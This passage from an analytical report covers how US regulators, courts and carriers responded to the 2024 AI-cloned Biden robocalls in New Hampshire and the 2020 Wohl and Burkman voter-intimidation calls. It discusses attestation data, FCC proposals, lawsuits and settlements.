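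Blocking may also deter a carrier more than a fine does. A carrier sells the ability to reach other people's phones, so it has almost nothing left to sell if other carriers refuse its calls. A profitable company can absorb a $2 million fine or, after *FCC v. AT&T*, contest it before a jury. Blocking needs no lawsuit by the Justice Department and works even against a company with no money.

Blocking a carrier also harms customers who did nothing wrong. Lingo's parent company describes its customers as small and medium-sized businesses and consumers. Had other carriers blocked Lingo, those customers would have been unable to reach much of the country because of calls they had nothing to do with. This gives regulators a reason to hesitate, particularly over a large carrier. They have less reason to hesitate over a small carrier with mostly illegal traffic, but its owners may be able to start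 again under another name.

The FCC can cut off a carrier more completely by removing it from the Robocall Mitigation Database. Carriers must submit to the database a certification and a plan for preventing illegal calls, and other carriers may accept calls only from companies with a filing there. The database listed 10,872 providers in April 2026. The law firm Mintz (2025) reported that the FCC was still acting against deficient filings in September 2025. Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026) reports that on 13 November 2026 the agency gave all carriers two days to stop accepting traffic from eight providers that had repeatedly ignored traceback requests, which they must answer within 24 hours.

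Eight of nearly 11,000 providers is a tiny share, but illegal calling seems heavily concentrated. ZipDX, a company that analyses robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had examined. If that is roughly true of the whole network, removing a few dozen companies could greatly reduce illegal calls, as long as they stay out and their customers cannot easily find replacements.

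### How often carriers sign false numbers

Careless signing continued after the Lingo case. The FCC's May 2026 proposal includes figures from companies and trade groups. One is an October 2025 estimate from Numeracle, which sells caller-identity services, that 48% of illegal calls carry an A-level attestation.

Many of those signatures may be correct. A fraudster who rents a number from the carrier that signs the call has a verified link to that number, so the carrier can properly give the call an A. The rating covers only the caller's link to the number, not whether the message is honest.

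Calls that display a false number are a better measure of bad signing. The American Bankers Association and other groups examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half carried an A or a B, though this figure somewhat overstates the problem because a B can be proper on a spoofed call. Transaction Network Services (TNS), a call-analysis company, examined calls displaying invalid numbers, which should never receive an A. In the first half of 2025, some of the largest carriers gave an A to about 8% of these calls, and smaller carriers gave one to 57%. In a release on its 2026 robocall report, TNS concluded that an A now offers less assurance that a call is legitimate.

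TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) gives more recent figures, based on calls received by hundreds of carriers that use the company's software.

| Attestation level | Share of all calls received | Robocalls as a share of calls at that level |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% |

An A is still informative, because in these figures a call with a C was about five times as likely to be a robocall as a call with an A. But calls with an A are so much more common that they made up roughly four in ten of the signed robocalls. TransNexus does not separate illegal robocalls from lawful ones. Among the ten carriers with the highest proportion of robocalls among their signed calls, 71% of calls carried an A and very few carried a B, which would fit a policy like Lingo's of giving an A to nearly every call.

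Five years after the FCC's deadline, only 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature, the highest share TransNexus had recorded. The receiving carrier had no attestation to rely on for the rest.

The Governance Authority issues the tokens that carriers need to sign calls and can revoke them, but it has seldom done so for false signatures. It told FCC staff that it had never permanently revoked a token on its own initiative except over unpaid fees or missing revenue data. It has revoked some after FCC enforcement, and it says other carriers corrected their practices after complaints. Carriers that sign carelessly have therefore faced little risk of losing their tokens unless the FCC acted first.

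### New rules and proposals

Carriers already have a know-your-customer duty to take "affirmative, effective measures" to prevent new and renewing customers from making illegal calls, but the rule lets them choose the measures. Nearly two years after Simington called for clear standards, the FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026) asked for comment on specific standards, several modelled on Lingo's decree.

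The FCC adopted this plan for comment on 30 April 2026. It would require an originating carrier to collect every customer's name, physical address, government identification number and a second phone number before connecting the customer. A high-volume customer would also have to state what the calls were for, such as a political campaign. The carrier would check these details against supporting records and keep them for four years after the customer left, to match the time limit for penalising illegal spoofing. The FCC listed warning signs that should prompt closer checks, including a newly created website, a virtual office and payment in cryptocurrency.

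The FCC also proposed a standard fine of $2,500 for each call that breaks the know-your-customer rule. At that rate, the fine for Lingo's 2,000 verified calls would be $5 million, two and a half times what the agency proposed in 2024. The comment period closed on 27 July 2026, according to Mondaq (2026).

The May proposal would require carriers that accept calls from other carriers to collect details of those carriers' owners, former names and regulatory history, which would make it harder for a banned company to return under a new name. The FCC also wants to write the three attestation levels into its own rules, specify what a carrier must do to justify each one, and make the Governance Authority investigate misuse more actively.

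Under a 2024 order, a carrier may hire another company to do the technical signing, but it must choose the attestation level itself and use its own certificate. This prevents a carrier from avoiding responsibility by using a contractor's signature. The rule would not have changed the New Hampshire case, because Lingo's mistake was leaving its customer to check the numbers.

The newest rules deal with access to phone numbers. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reported that the FCC voted on 19 November to bar several Chinese telecom companies from getting US numbers directly. Internet phone companies will also need new national-security certifications before they can get numbers directly, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. These rules may hinder callers who rent large blocks of numbers, but they would do little against someone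 like Kramer, who displayed somebody else's number.

### Objections from carriers

The phone industry has objected to the cost and rigidity of the proposed checks. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Weighs Efforts to Address Robocalls as Industry Pushes Back* (2026) describes commenters urging caution before the April vote. WISPA, a trade group for smaller internet providers, raised concerns about the burden on small companies. By the FCC's count, about 92% of local phone companies have 1,500 or fewer employees. The agency tentatively concluded that the extra cost would be minimal because many carriers already make such checks, but that reasoning doesn't cover small carriers that have never made them, and the agency gave no dollar estimate.

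The Cloud Communications Alliance, another trade group, suggested letting a carrier rely on checks someone else had already done. The FCC declined for the time being, saying this could create a loophole. Its caution was reasonable, because Lingo had relied on Life's assurances in much the same way. Other groups asked for guidance that would shield carriers from enforcement if they followed it. That idea fits Shavell's argument for excusing companies that make a proper check, but the protection would have to require real verification. Otherwise, carriers could qualify by filling in another tick-box form.

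The rule in Lingo's decree could also harm lawful callers if every carrier followed it. A business may legitimately display its main office number when it calls from a different line, and campaigns do the same. If a campaign displayed an office number from one carrier but placed calls through another, its calls would get a B instead of an A, and some receiving carriers might be more inclined to label them as spam.

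The National Law Review notes that the May proposal would extend carriers' duties from high volumes of illegal traffic to all illegal calls. Carriers often cannot tell which calls are illegal, because they do not normally see whether a voter has consented to recorded calls. Faced with large penalties, some carriers may decide to turn away political callers. The proposal would require carriers' measures to be effective but not perfect, so its impact would depend largely on how strictly the FCC enforced it.

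Even a carrier that checks thoroughly may check only its direct customer. In New Hampshire, the dialling companies were better placed than Lingo to ask who Kramer was and why his message was in the president's voice. In its April proposal, the FCC asks whether carriers should collect more information from customers that use dialling platforms with weak checks of their own.

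## The voters' lawsuit against the consultant and the dialling companies

On 14 March 2024 the League of Women Voters (a nonpartisan civic organisation), its state affiliate and three New Hampshire voters sued in federal court over the fake Biden calls. *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer* was the only proceeding to name Steve Kramer, both dialling companies and Lingo Telecom together. It ended in November 2025 with a nationwide injunction against Kramer and an order that he pay each of the three voters $7,500. The companies had settled earlier that year, and the dialling companies paid no damages.

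The League of Women Voters' *Complaint* (2024) originally named only Kramer, Lingo and Life Corporation. The plaintiffs added Voice Broadcasting in May but never sued Paul Carpenter or ElevenLabs. They sought damages and a court order requiring the companies to adopt policies against unlawful calls to voters.

### The request for an early injunction

The plaintiffs wanted protection before the November 2024 election, so in April they asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains defendants while a case continues. The order would have barred all four defendants from distributing AI-generated robocalls that impersonated anyone without written consent, calls spoofed without consent, or mass communications that broke any applicable law.

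A phone company would have struggled to obey such an order. Lingo Telecom (2024) told the court that the federal Wiretap Act prohibits carriers from listening to calls, so it could not check whether a voice was AI-generated or a caller's purpose was unlawful. It pointed out that a request for money might come from a fraudster or from a grandson talking to his grandparents.

Lingo called itself "an innocent bystander" and argued that none of the claims applied to a carrier. It had not chosen the recipients, timing or content of the calls, and it said that a mistaken attestation intimidated nobody. Against the election-law claims, it cited Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability as the publisher of other people's material. Lingo argued that because STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based networks, its signatures on the calls proved it was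 running an "interactive computer service" that Section 230 protects. This defence doesn't obviously cover the attestations, which were Lingo's own statements, but the election-law claims were mostly about Kramer's message.

Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc advised the district judge against granting the injunction. According to Lingo, her report found that the plaintiffs had no evidence that similar calls would recur, and noted that Kramer was under indictment and that the three voters had shown they could recognise a fake. She also found the proposed order too vague because it didn't define terms such as "AI-generated" and "unlawful purpose". The district court refused the injunction on similar grounds, according to the League of Women Voters.

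The claims against Lingo ended without a ruling on its defences. Lingo had told the court that its FCC settlement made an injunction unnecessary, but the plaintiffs disputed this in the League of Women Voters' *Plaintiffs' Response to Notice of Settlement* (2024). In February 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire paused the claims against Lingo for settlement talks, and on 26 March the plaintiffs and Lingo dismissed them permanently. The League of Women Voters' *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal with Prejudice* (2025) mentions no payment or new duties, and neither side recovered its legal costs. If they made a separate agreement, they do not appear to have published it.

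### Suing over a call that fooled none of the plaintiffs

On the day Lingo left, District Judge Steven McAuliffe refused to dismiss the claims against Life and Voice Broadcasting. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they make a plausible case. The ruling therefore shows what the law might cover, but McAuliffe did not find that either company had broken it.

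The companies first challenged the plaintiffs' standing. To sue in federal court, a person must have suffered a real injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. The companies argued that the three voters had suffered no injury because all of them had realised the call was fake and had voted anyway. McAuliffe answered that the Voting Rights Act also prohibits attempts to intimidate voters, and that a "clumsy and unsuccessful" attempt still has victims. Under the TCPA, receiving an unlawful call is enough of an injury to sue.

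If the companies had won this argument, few people could have sued. A voter who believed the recording may never have learned that it was false, so the people most likely to sue are those who recognised it as fake.

McAuliffe considered the League's own standing a much closer question. The Supreme Court had held in June 2024, in a case about an abortion drug, that an organisation cannot create an injury by spending money to oppose something. Lingo had argued that the League's core business was registering voters and that the robocalls did not prevent this. McAuliffe thought the League's work also included advising people about voting and combating voter suppression. The League said it had diverted staff and money to warn voters and update its election website.

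He compared the League to a housing charity that the Supreme Court had allowed to sue in 1982 after a landlord lied about which flats were available. But the landlord had lied to the charity's own employees, while Kramer's recording deceived voters, not the League. An appeals court might have considered that difference important, but the companies settled before any appeal.

### How "save your vote" can be a threat

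Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act prohibits intimidating, threatening or coercing anyone for voting or attempting to vote. The companies argued that the recording was misinformation at most, and that section 11(b) does not cover misinformation alone. The recording contained no threat of the usual kind, which warns listeners of harm if they disobey.

McAuliffe relied on rulings about a 2020 robocall scheme in which a New York federal court held that a threat need not be violent. A message can qualify if a reasonable recipient who knows the context would understand it as a threat of injury intended to deter them from voting. The injury can be legal or economic. In this case, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire identified the threatened injury as the loss or dilution of a person's November vote if they also voted in the primary.

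McAuliffe also counted the line claiming that a primary vote would help Donald Trump, but this is weaker support for his conclusion because campaigns constantly warn that a choice will help the other side. "Save your vote" is stronger support because it implies that the voter will personally lose a legal right.

Even so, this reading stretches the word "threat". The recording gave a false account of how elections work, and the speaker did not propose to take anyone's vote away. If other courts accept the reasoning, section 11(b) will cover many lies about what happens to people who vote. It might still not cover a call that gives the wrong election date, since that gives voters nothing to fear.

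Courts have also not settled whether private citizens can sue under section 11(b). The Justice Department supported their right to sue in a July 2024 filing in this case, according to Telecompetitor. A federal trial court in Washington state had reached the same conclusion in 2023, but one in Alabama disagreed in May 2025. Lingo had raised the question, but because Lingo left the case, the motion McAuliffe decided no longer included it. Saint-Marc later assumed, without deciding, that private citizens could sue.

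The League's legal director, Caren Short, called the eventual judgment a "critical precedent". Other judges may find its reasoning persuasive, but a trial court's ruling does not bind them. The ruling also left open a basic question about section 11(b).

### What Voice Broadcasting's sentence implied

The dialling companies argued that the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that either company knew what the recording contained or what it was for. But Voice Broadcasting had proposed an opt-out sentence, and McAuliffe inferred from this that the company knew what the message said and had noticed that it lacked the opt-out the law requires.

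Someone who checked the recording for an opt-out would presumably have heard a voice like the president's telling his own supporters not to vote that Tuesday. They might not have known that the voice was a clone or that Sullivan had not agreed to let her number be used. Politicians often record messages for robocalls, and a dialling company might add an opt-out to a recording without paying much attention to the rest. The sentence is good evidence that Voice Broadcasting knew what the message said, but weaker evidence that it knew about the fraud.

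A trial would probably also have examined the company's history with Kramer. The League of Women Voters alleged that he had leased the company's dialling equipment since 2010 and used its services for hundreds of projects involving millions of election calls. Staff who had worked with him for years had reason to trust him, but they could also have asked which client had ordered a message from Biden. Prosecutors accused Kramer of inventing a client's name, which suggests that somebody may have asked.

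### Who "initiates" a robocall

The TCPA makes it unlawful to "initiate" certain calls but does not define the word. In 2013 the FCC said a company initiates a call by taking the steps needed to place it physically. In 2015 it extended this to anyone so involved in a particular call that they should count as having initiated it. Under that approach, it matters whether the company running a calling platform knowingly let clients use it unlawfully or wilfully helped them spoof numbers.

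Voice Broadcasting seems to meet the 2013 test, because the FCC said the company "initiated" 9,581 calls using Life's equipment. McAuliffe noted this but assumed, for the purposes of the motion, that neither company had initiated any calls. He held that both might still be liable, depending on how much they knew and how closely they were involved. He quoted a Wisconsin judge's warning that an autodialling provider "cannot blithely sit back and blame his customers".

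He also cited a Florida case in which a phone company kept connecting fraudulent calls after receiving about 250 notices about them. The plaintiffs had weaker evidence against the dialling companies. They could point to one suspicious order from a long-standing client and a 2003 FCC citation against Life for unsolicited recorded advertisements.

Basing liability on knowledge can also discourage companies from checking, a problem like the one Arlen described. Voice Broadcasting's attempt to supply a missing opt-out became the best evidence against it, so another dialling company might conclude it is safer not to listen to clients' recordings. A fixed duty to review every recording would remove that incentive.

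Three months after this ruling, the Supreme Court decided *McLaughlin*, which lets another judge reject the FCC's 2015 approach and ask only who placed the call. That would help a carrier like Lingo more than it would help Voice Broadcasting.

### Landlines and state law

All three voters received the call on a landline, where political robocalls do not need prior consent. The companies argued that the calls were therefore exempt. McAuliffe did not decide whether the calls were political, because even exempt calls need a working opt-out.

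FCC rules require an automated opt-out system that recipients can operate by voice or keypad. It must add the person's number to a do-not-call list and end the call at once. A message left on voicemail must also give a toll-free number that connects to the same system. The recording told listeners to press two, but McAuliffe analysed only the instruction to call Sullivan's number, which he said plainly broke the rules. His ruling confirmed, at least for a motion to dismiss, that a caller can lose the landline exemption by failing to provide a working opt-out.

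The state claims rest on two New Hampshire laws. One requires callers who use recorded political messages to identify, within 30 seconds, whom the message is for and who paid for it. The other prohibits misrepresenting a call's origin, and also covers someone who makes a call knowing that another person has falsified the number. It could readily apply to a dialling company if a plaintiff can prove that the company knew the number was false.

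An injured person can recover at least $1,000 under each law. The companies argued that nobody here was injured, citing a 2014 case in which the state's supreme court rejected a claim by a candidate who was the subject of a robocall. But that candidate had never received the call. These voters had received it at home around dinner time, with no way to identify the caller or stop further calls, which McAuliffe found was enough to count as an injury.

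### The dialling companies' settlement

Life and Voice Broadcasting agreed to settle about six weeks after losing the motion. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025), which McAuliffe signed on 23 May, they acknowledged that Kramer's robocall "had the potential to intimidate voters" in violation of section 11(b). They did not admit breaking the law themselves. They agreed not to intimidate, threaten or coerce voters, and to put each calling campaign through these checks:

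1. The client signs a statement for every caller ID it wants to display, and the companies store these statements in a database.
2. Software confirms that a valid statement exists and that the client who signed it is the one using the number.
3. An employee checks the identities, listens to the recording, and approves or rejects the campaign.
4. If the employee finds spoofed numbers or an intimidating, threatening or coercive call, the companies cancel the contract without a refund, stop doing business with the client and alert the authorities.

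The companies must also staff a compliance team from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. Central Time and train it to recognise deceptive election messages.

The signed statement has much the same weakness as Lingo's tick-box form, because in both, the client vouches for itself. Kramer could have signed one for Sullivan's number, and the software would have confirmed only that he had signed it. The employee's review is more useful. A dialling company receives the audio before it places any calls, so it can listen without intercepting anyone's conversation. But the plan does not tell the employee to check whether the person whose voice is on the recording agreed to its use. Someone at Voice Broadcasting apparently heard Kramer's message and let it go out, so the plan's success depends heavily on the training.

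The companies paid no damages, and each side covered its own legal fees. The companies' obligations have no end date, unlike Lingo's under its FCC settlement. The court can punish a breach as contempt, but the judgment requires no regular reports and appoints no outside monitor, so the plaintiffs would have to discover a breach and then return to court.

### No government fine for the dialling companies

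No government agency appears to have fined Life or Voice Broadcasting over the calls. On 6 February 2024 the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office ordered Life to stop violating the state's voter-suppression law, subpoenaed its records, and reserved the right to take further action over Life's past conduct. The same day, a task force of state attorneys general warned Life that it might be violating the TCPA and the Truth in Caller ID Act, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Josh Stein Issues Bipartisan Warning to Suspected Election Scam AI*. The FCC used Life's records as evidence against Kramer, but its order against him lists penalties only for him and Lingo.

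Proving what the companies knew may have been the main obstacle. The voter-suppression law and the Truth in Caller ID Act both require proof of knowledge or intent, and Kramer had said that the dialling company knew nothing. Investigators may also have wanted Life, which had given them Kramer's name, to keep cooperating.

A TCPA claim would have avoided that problem, and the New Hampshire attorney general said in February 2024 that the investigation covered possible TCPA violations. But the state would have had to show that the companies initiated the calls or were otherwise responsible for them. It does not appear to have tried, so only the voters' settlement bound the dialling companies to change how they check their clients.

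### The default judgment against Kramer

Kramer never responded to the lawsuit and apparently tried to avoid being served. The court entered a default against him in August 2024, which meant he had conceded the plaintiffs' factual allegations. The plaintiffs could not get a final judgment against him while their claims against the companies were pending, so they asked again after the companies settled.

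In her *Report and Recommendation* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2025), released on 17 October, Saint-Marc advised ruling against Kramer on all four claims. He had dialled none of the numbers himself, but she considered him liable under the TCPA for what the dialling companies did as his agents. She also found that his acquittal did not bar the civil claims.

Each voter was entitled to $500 under the TCPA and $1,000 under each of the two state laws. Saint-Marc relied on the FCC's findings as persuasive evidence that Kramer had acted knowingly and wilfully, and therefore tripled the $2,500 total. The Voting Rights Act claim added no money, so the award does not depend on whether private citizens can sue under section 11(b).

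The plaintiffs also asked for an order forbidding Kramer to violate the laws at issue in the case. Saint-Marc rejected this as an "obey the law" injunction, because someone who could be punished for contempt needs to know exactly what the court has prohibited. She instead proposed specific prohibitions that apply throughout the United States. They bar Kramer from running deceptive robocall schemes that intimidate voters, using false caller IDs on election calls, misrepresenting where campaign calls come from, and sending recorded political messages that do not identify their sponsor and funder.

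The injunction also prohibits using an autodialler for election calls that carry a recording manipulated, without the speaker's consent, to make them appear to say something they did not say. This prohibition may be narrow because it adopts the TCPA's definition of an autodialler, which the Supreme Court limited in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. Kramer supplied a list of chosen voters, so he could argue that the prohibition would not cover a repeat of the New Hampshire calls. The rest of the injunction would still cover such calls if he hid their source again.

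Saint-Marc had doubted in 2024 that the plaintiffs faced future harm, but she now thought Kramer was likely to continue, given his attitude. By then he had conceded the allegations, and the FCC had found that he showed no remorse. McAuliffe accepted her recommendations, according to The Center Square, and entered judgment on 21 November 2025. If Kramer violates the injunction, a judge can punish him for contempt without relying on the two statutes that prosecutors used unsuccessfully at his criminal trial.

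Kramer said he would not pay the $22,500. He told a reporter by email that he had not responded to the lawsuit "because I was already acquitted on 22 counts", Insurance Journal reported, and he dismissed the case as a publicity stunt. The timing does not support his explanation, because the court entered the default almost ten months before the jury acquitted him. His refusal also has less legal force against the voters than against the FCC. The voters already have a court judgment, which accrues interest, and they can start collection proceedings without proving their case again. One of their lawyers, Courtney Hostetler, said they would explore further action if he didn't pay. It is unclear whether they have since recovered anything.

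### What the case cost to bring

The filing that dismissed Lingo lists 14 lawyers for the plaintiffs, from the law firms Akin Gump and Preti Flaherty and the advocacy group Free Speech For People. The case took 20 months. The plaintiffs asked for legal fees, but neither the settlements nor the judgment that Saint-Marc recommended awarded any. A voter acting alone would have had little reason to put in so much work for a possible $7,500, especially against a defendant who might never pay.

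The total was small partly because only three voters sued, and they sued for themselves rather than for everyone who received the call. In a class action, damages of $7,500 for each of the 9,581 calls would have come to about $72 million. Walter Monk, who controls the dialling companies, had reported sales of $14.6 million for his business in 2020. A class action could therefore have threatened the companies' survival, though the plaintiffs would still have had to prove what the companies knew.

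## An election robocall scheme of 2020 that used no AI

On 26 August 2020 two right-wing activists, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, sent about 85,000 phone numbers a recorded call with false warnings about voting by mail. They aimed it at Black neighbourhoods, hired an actress to read the script and displayed Burkman's own phone number on caller ID. They later pleaded guilty in Ohio and no contest in Michigan, accepted a $1 million judgment in New York and received a $5.1 million FCC fine. Judge McAuliffe used the New York rulings' definition of a threat in the New Hampshire voters' lawsuit.

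### The message and its targets

The actress introduced herself as "Tamika Taylor" from Project 1599, which she called a civil rights organisation founded by the two men. She falsely claimed that police would use the details of people who voted by mail to track down old warrants, that credit card companies would use them to collect debts, and that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention wanted them to trace people for mandatory vaccines. She ended by telling listeners to "stay safe and beware of vote by mail", at a time when voting in person meant risking infection with Covid-19.

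The New York Attorney General's *Complaint in Intervention* (2021) connects the invented name with Tamika Palmer, whom news reports had often called "Tamika Taylor". Police shot and killed Palmer's daughter, Breonna Taylor, in her home in 2020.

Wohl emailed Burkman the recording just after midnight on 25 August and proposed sending it to "black neighborhoods" in seven cities. Burkman chose a slightly different list: Cleveland, Minneapolis, Chicago, Pittsburgh, Detroit, New York, Philadelphia and his home town of Arlington, Virginia. Officials later counted nearly 12,000 recipients in Detroit, about 5,500 in New York and 3,500 in Cleveland and East Cleveland. The FCC (2023) also found calls made on 14 September.

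The main round of calls cost $1,000, and Wohl paid the actress $250, according to the National Coalition on Black Civic Participation's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Joint Motion for Summary Judgment* (2022). That comes to about a cent and a half per call. Kramer estimated that his 9,581 calls cost $500, or about five cents each. He paid $150 for his AI-generated audio, only $100 less than Wohl paid the actress, though she was playing a fictional person and he needed a voice that people would recognise as the president's.

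### The New York civil case

The National Coalition on Black Civic Participation and eight voters sued in federal court in New York on 16 October 2020. Ten days later, at a telephone hearing, both men, who had no lawyer with them, told Judge Victor Marrero that they had prepared the message and had it sent.

On 28 October Marrero temporarily barred them from sending more such calls and ordered them to phone every recipient again to explain that a federal court had found the first message false and intimidating. He gave them until five o'clock the next day to prove they had done it. Their lawyer instead sent a letter about the difficulty of complying while they faced criminal charges, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Enjoining False Robocalls About Voting by Mail* (2023). On 30 October Marrero still could not tell whether they had obeyed, and it is unclear how many voters heard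 the correction before the election on 3 November.

On 8 March 2023, Marrero ruled against them on every claim, without a trial. He found that they had violated section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act, the Ku Klux Klan Act of 1871 (which allows lawsuits over conspiracies to intimidate voters), the Civil Rights Act of 1957 and New York law. The men had defended the call as political opinion, but Marrero called it "a calculated attempt to deter Black voters", according to Democracy Docket's *New York Attorney General Announces Settlement With 2020 Robocall Perpetrators*.

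The parties settled in April 2024, a week before a jury was due to consider remedies. The two men accepted a $1 million judgment in favour of the attorney general's office, the coalition and the individual voters, which they can satisfy by paying $393,000 on schedule. The debt would rise to $1.25 million if they failed to pay at least $105,000 by the end of 2024 and did not make up the shortfall within 30 days. The discount gives people of limited means a strong reason to keep paying, but neither side appears to have published how much the men have paid.

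The settlement also bars Wohl and Burkman for eight years from knowingly using false information in mass messages to intimidate or deter voters. They acknowledged that their call had distressed one plaintiff, Gene Steinberg, so much that he took his name off the voter rolls and did not vote, according to Law&Crime's *KKK Act suit against Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman set to end*.

### When a dialling platform is liable for its client's message

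New York's attorney general joined the lawsuit in May 2021 and added two defendants, the California dialling company Message Communications and its owner, Robert Mahanian. They asked Marrero to dismiss the claims, arguing that they had only carried someone else's message and that Section 230, the law Lingo later cited in New Hampshire, protected them.

On 17 September 2021, Marrero let the claims proceed because the state had adequately alleged that Mahanian "knew of the content or purpose of the robocalls". He relied mainly on an email in which Burkman told Mahanian that a cheque was in the post and "then we attack", according to Law&Crime's *Telecom That Sent Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman's 'Intimidating' Robocalls*. Marrero took "we attack" to suggest that Mahanian understood the calls' disruptive purpose. The email is thin evidence, since people in politics often talk about attacking, but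 the state did not yet have to prove its claims.

The state had also alleged that the company made no checks. Marrero saw no conflict between the two allegations, because a company can know what a message says without checking whether it is true or lawful. Under this test, a platform that has heard a threatening message cannot excuse itself by saying it never considered whether the message was illegal.

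He said he needed more facts to decide whether the company was the kind of online service that Section 230 covers. Even if it was, he said, the state had adequately alleged that the company acted as "more than a passive publisher or neutral intermediary".

The attorney general argued for a broader test, under which a platform should know what its clients' messages say because federal rules require a recorded message to identify the caller. The telecoms law blog TCPAWorld's *WOAH* (2021) called this "an incredible argument" because it implies a duty to review every message. It read the ruling as covering platforms that knew or should have known. The passages quoted by Law&Crime rely on actual knowledge, a narrower test that, like McAuliffe's later ruling, gives companies a reason not to listen to the messages.

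Neither version went to trial. Message Communications settled in June 2022 and agreed to pay $50,000, 50 times what Burkman's cheque had brought in, to the New Yorkers who had received the calls. That was about $9 for each number. The company also had to send a voter-protection robocall and stop knowingly transmitting calls that intimidate voters, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *NY AG Settles With Robocall Company in Ongoing Voter Intimidation Lawsuit*. TransNexus' *State attorneys general driving robocall mitigation* adds that the settlement included a plan for preventing illegal calls.

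### The FCC fine

The FCC fined the two men and Burkman's lobbying firm $5,134,500 in June 2023, or $4,500 for each of 1,141 calls. The calls displayed Burkman's real number, so the agency relied on the TCPA's consent rule for calls to mobile phones instead of the law against spoofing.

FCC staff compared the dialling companies' records with a database of mobile numbers and then phoned each of the 1,141 recipients. Only two gave interviews, and both said they had not consented to the calls. The FCC considered this sufficient because a caller has to prove consent, and the men offered no evidence of it.

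Burkman and Wohl argued that the FCC should have pursued the dialling platforms, since the two men had not dialled the numbers themselves. According to the FCC's *In the Matter of John M. Burkman Jacob Alexander Wohl* (2023), they were so involved that they counted as having made the calls, because they had supplied the recording and chosen the postal areas, timing and number of calls. The FCC subpoenaed the platforms for evidence but fined neither of them. It later used Life Corporation's records against Kramer in a similar way.

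Only 1.3% of the calls went to mobile phones. One platform had shown Burkman an option to exclude them, but he had not used it. If he had, the FCC would have had little or no case under this rule, and nearly all the recipients would still have heard the same lies about voting. The agency stressed that the message's content played no part in the fine.

The men said the penalty would bankrupt them but supplied no tax returns or accounts, so the FCC did not reduce it. The FCC said it would refer the debt to the Justice Department if they did not pay. Neither agency appears to have announced a payment or a collection suit. If the fine remains unpaid, the government has until June 2028 to sue.

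### The Ohio and Michigan prosecutions

In October 2022 each man pleaded guilty in Ohio to one count of telecommunications fraud. Michigan Public (2022) reported that a judge sentenced them the following month to probation, fines and 500 hours of helping people register to vote. Legal News' *Judge orders men who made fake robocalls to register voters* (2022) reports that Wohl expressed "absolute regret and shame" in court. When the FCC proposed its fine the previous year, he had told The Washington Times (2021) that he would not "be deterred or discouraged".

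Michigan charged them in October 2020, but the case took more than five years to reach sentencing. They argued that the state's voter-intimidation law was too broad and violated their right to free speech. The Michigan Supreme Court upheld the law but told the Court of Appeals to read it narrowly enough to exclude protected speech. In December 2024 the Court of Appeals decided that the calls, as alleged, were not protected, and in June 2025 the state Supreme Court declined to hear the case again.

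On 1 August 2025 both men pleaded no contest to four counts of voter intimidation, conspiracy and using a computer to commit those crimes. Pleading no contest means accepting a conviction without admitting guilt. The intimidation and conspiracy counts each carried up to five years in prison, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Burkman and Wohl Plead to Intimidating Voters in Robocall Case* (2025). On 1 December a judge gave them one year of probation. MIRS, a Michigan political news service, said they did not have to report to a probation officer.

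The light sentence came from an agreement between the judge and the defendants, who could have withdrawn their pleas if she had departed from it. State prosecutors took no part in the agreement, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Burkman and Wohl Sentenced for Intimidating Voters in Robocall Case* (2025). The year of probation was due to end on 1 December 2026.

### How much of the difference AI explains

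| | Wohl and Burkman, 2020 | New Hampshire, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Actress playing an invented person | AI clone of Biden |
| Caller ID | Burkman's own number | Sullivan's number |
| Criminal cases | Pleas in two states; probation, fines and community service | Acquittal on every count |
| FCC fine on the callers | $5.1 million, for calling mobiles without consent | $6 million, for spoofing |
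| Civil judgment against the callers | $1 million, or $393,000 if paid on schedule | $22,500 |
| Dialling company | $50,000 and a compliance plan | No damages; a compliance plan |
| Carrier | No known penalty | $1 million and a compliance plan |

The use of AI explains little of the difference between the two cases. Wohl and Burkman interfered with a general election, so they could not call it a straw poll, and they pleaded instead of going before a jury. The New York judgment was larger partly because the state's attorney general joined the private plaintiffs and sought $500 for every call to a New York number. New Hampshire's attorney general did not join the voters' lawsuit. No carrier could have faced a case like Lingo's in 2020, because the deadline for signing calls was still ten months away and the displayed number was genuine.

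Timing also mattered, because the 2020 calls went out ten weeks before the election, which left a judge time to order a correction, while Kramer's went out less than two days before the polls opened.

Imitating Biden, with or without AI, made a claim under section 11(b) harder to argue. Wohl and Burkman used a spokeswoman voters didn't know, so their message had to frighten people, and its threats of arrest and debt collection fit the section easily. Kramer could rely on Biden's authority and had less need for threats, so the New Hampshire plaintiffs had to argue that "save your vote" was a threat.

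### Whether the earlier penalties should have stopped Kramer

Kramer made his calls in January 2024, although the Ohio sentence, the FCC fine, the New York liability ruling and the dialling platform's settlement were already public. The New York payment terms and the Michigan sentence came later. In April 2024, eleven weeks after Kramer's calls, the plaintiffs' side described the New York settlement as "a marker for those who seek to engage in such efforts", as quoted in Style Magazine's *Individuals Behind Robocalls to Intimidate Black Voters Agree to Pay*.

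A person weighing the risk in January 2024 would have seen Wohl and Burkman on probation, registering voters, with a large fine they showed no sign of having paid. The two had named themselves in their recording, so Kramer could have learned little from their punishment about the chance of getting caught with a false number. He may not have known about their case, though he had worked with political robocalls for years.

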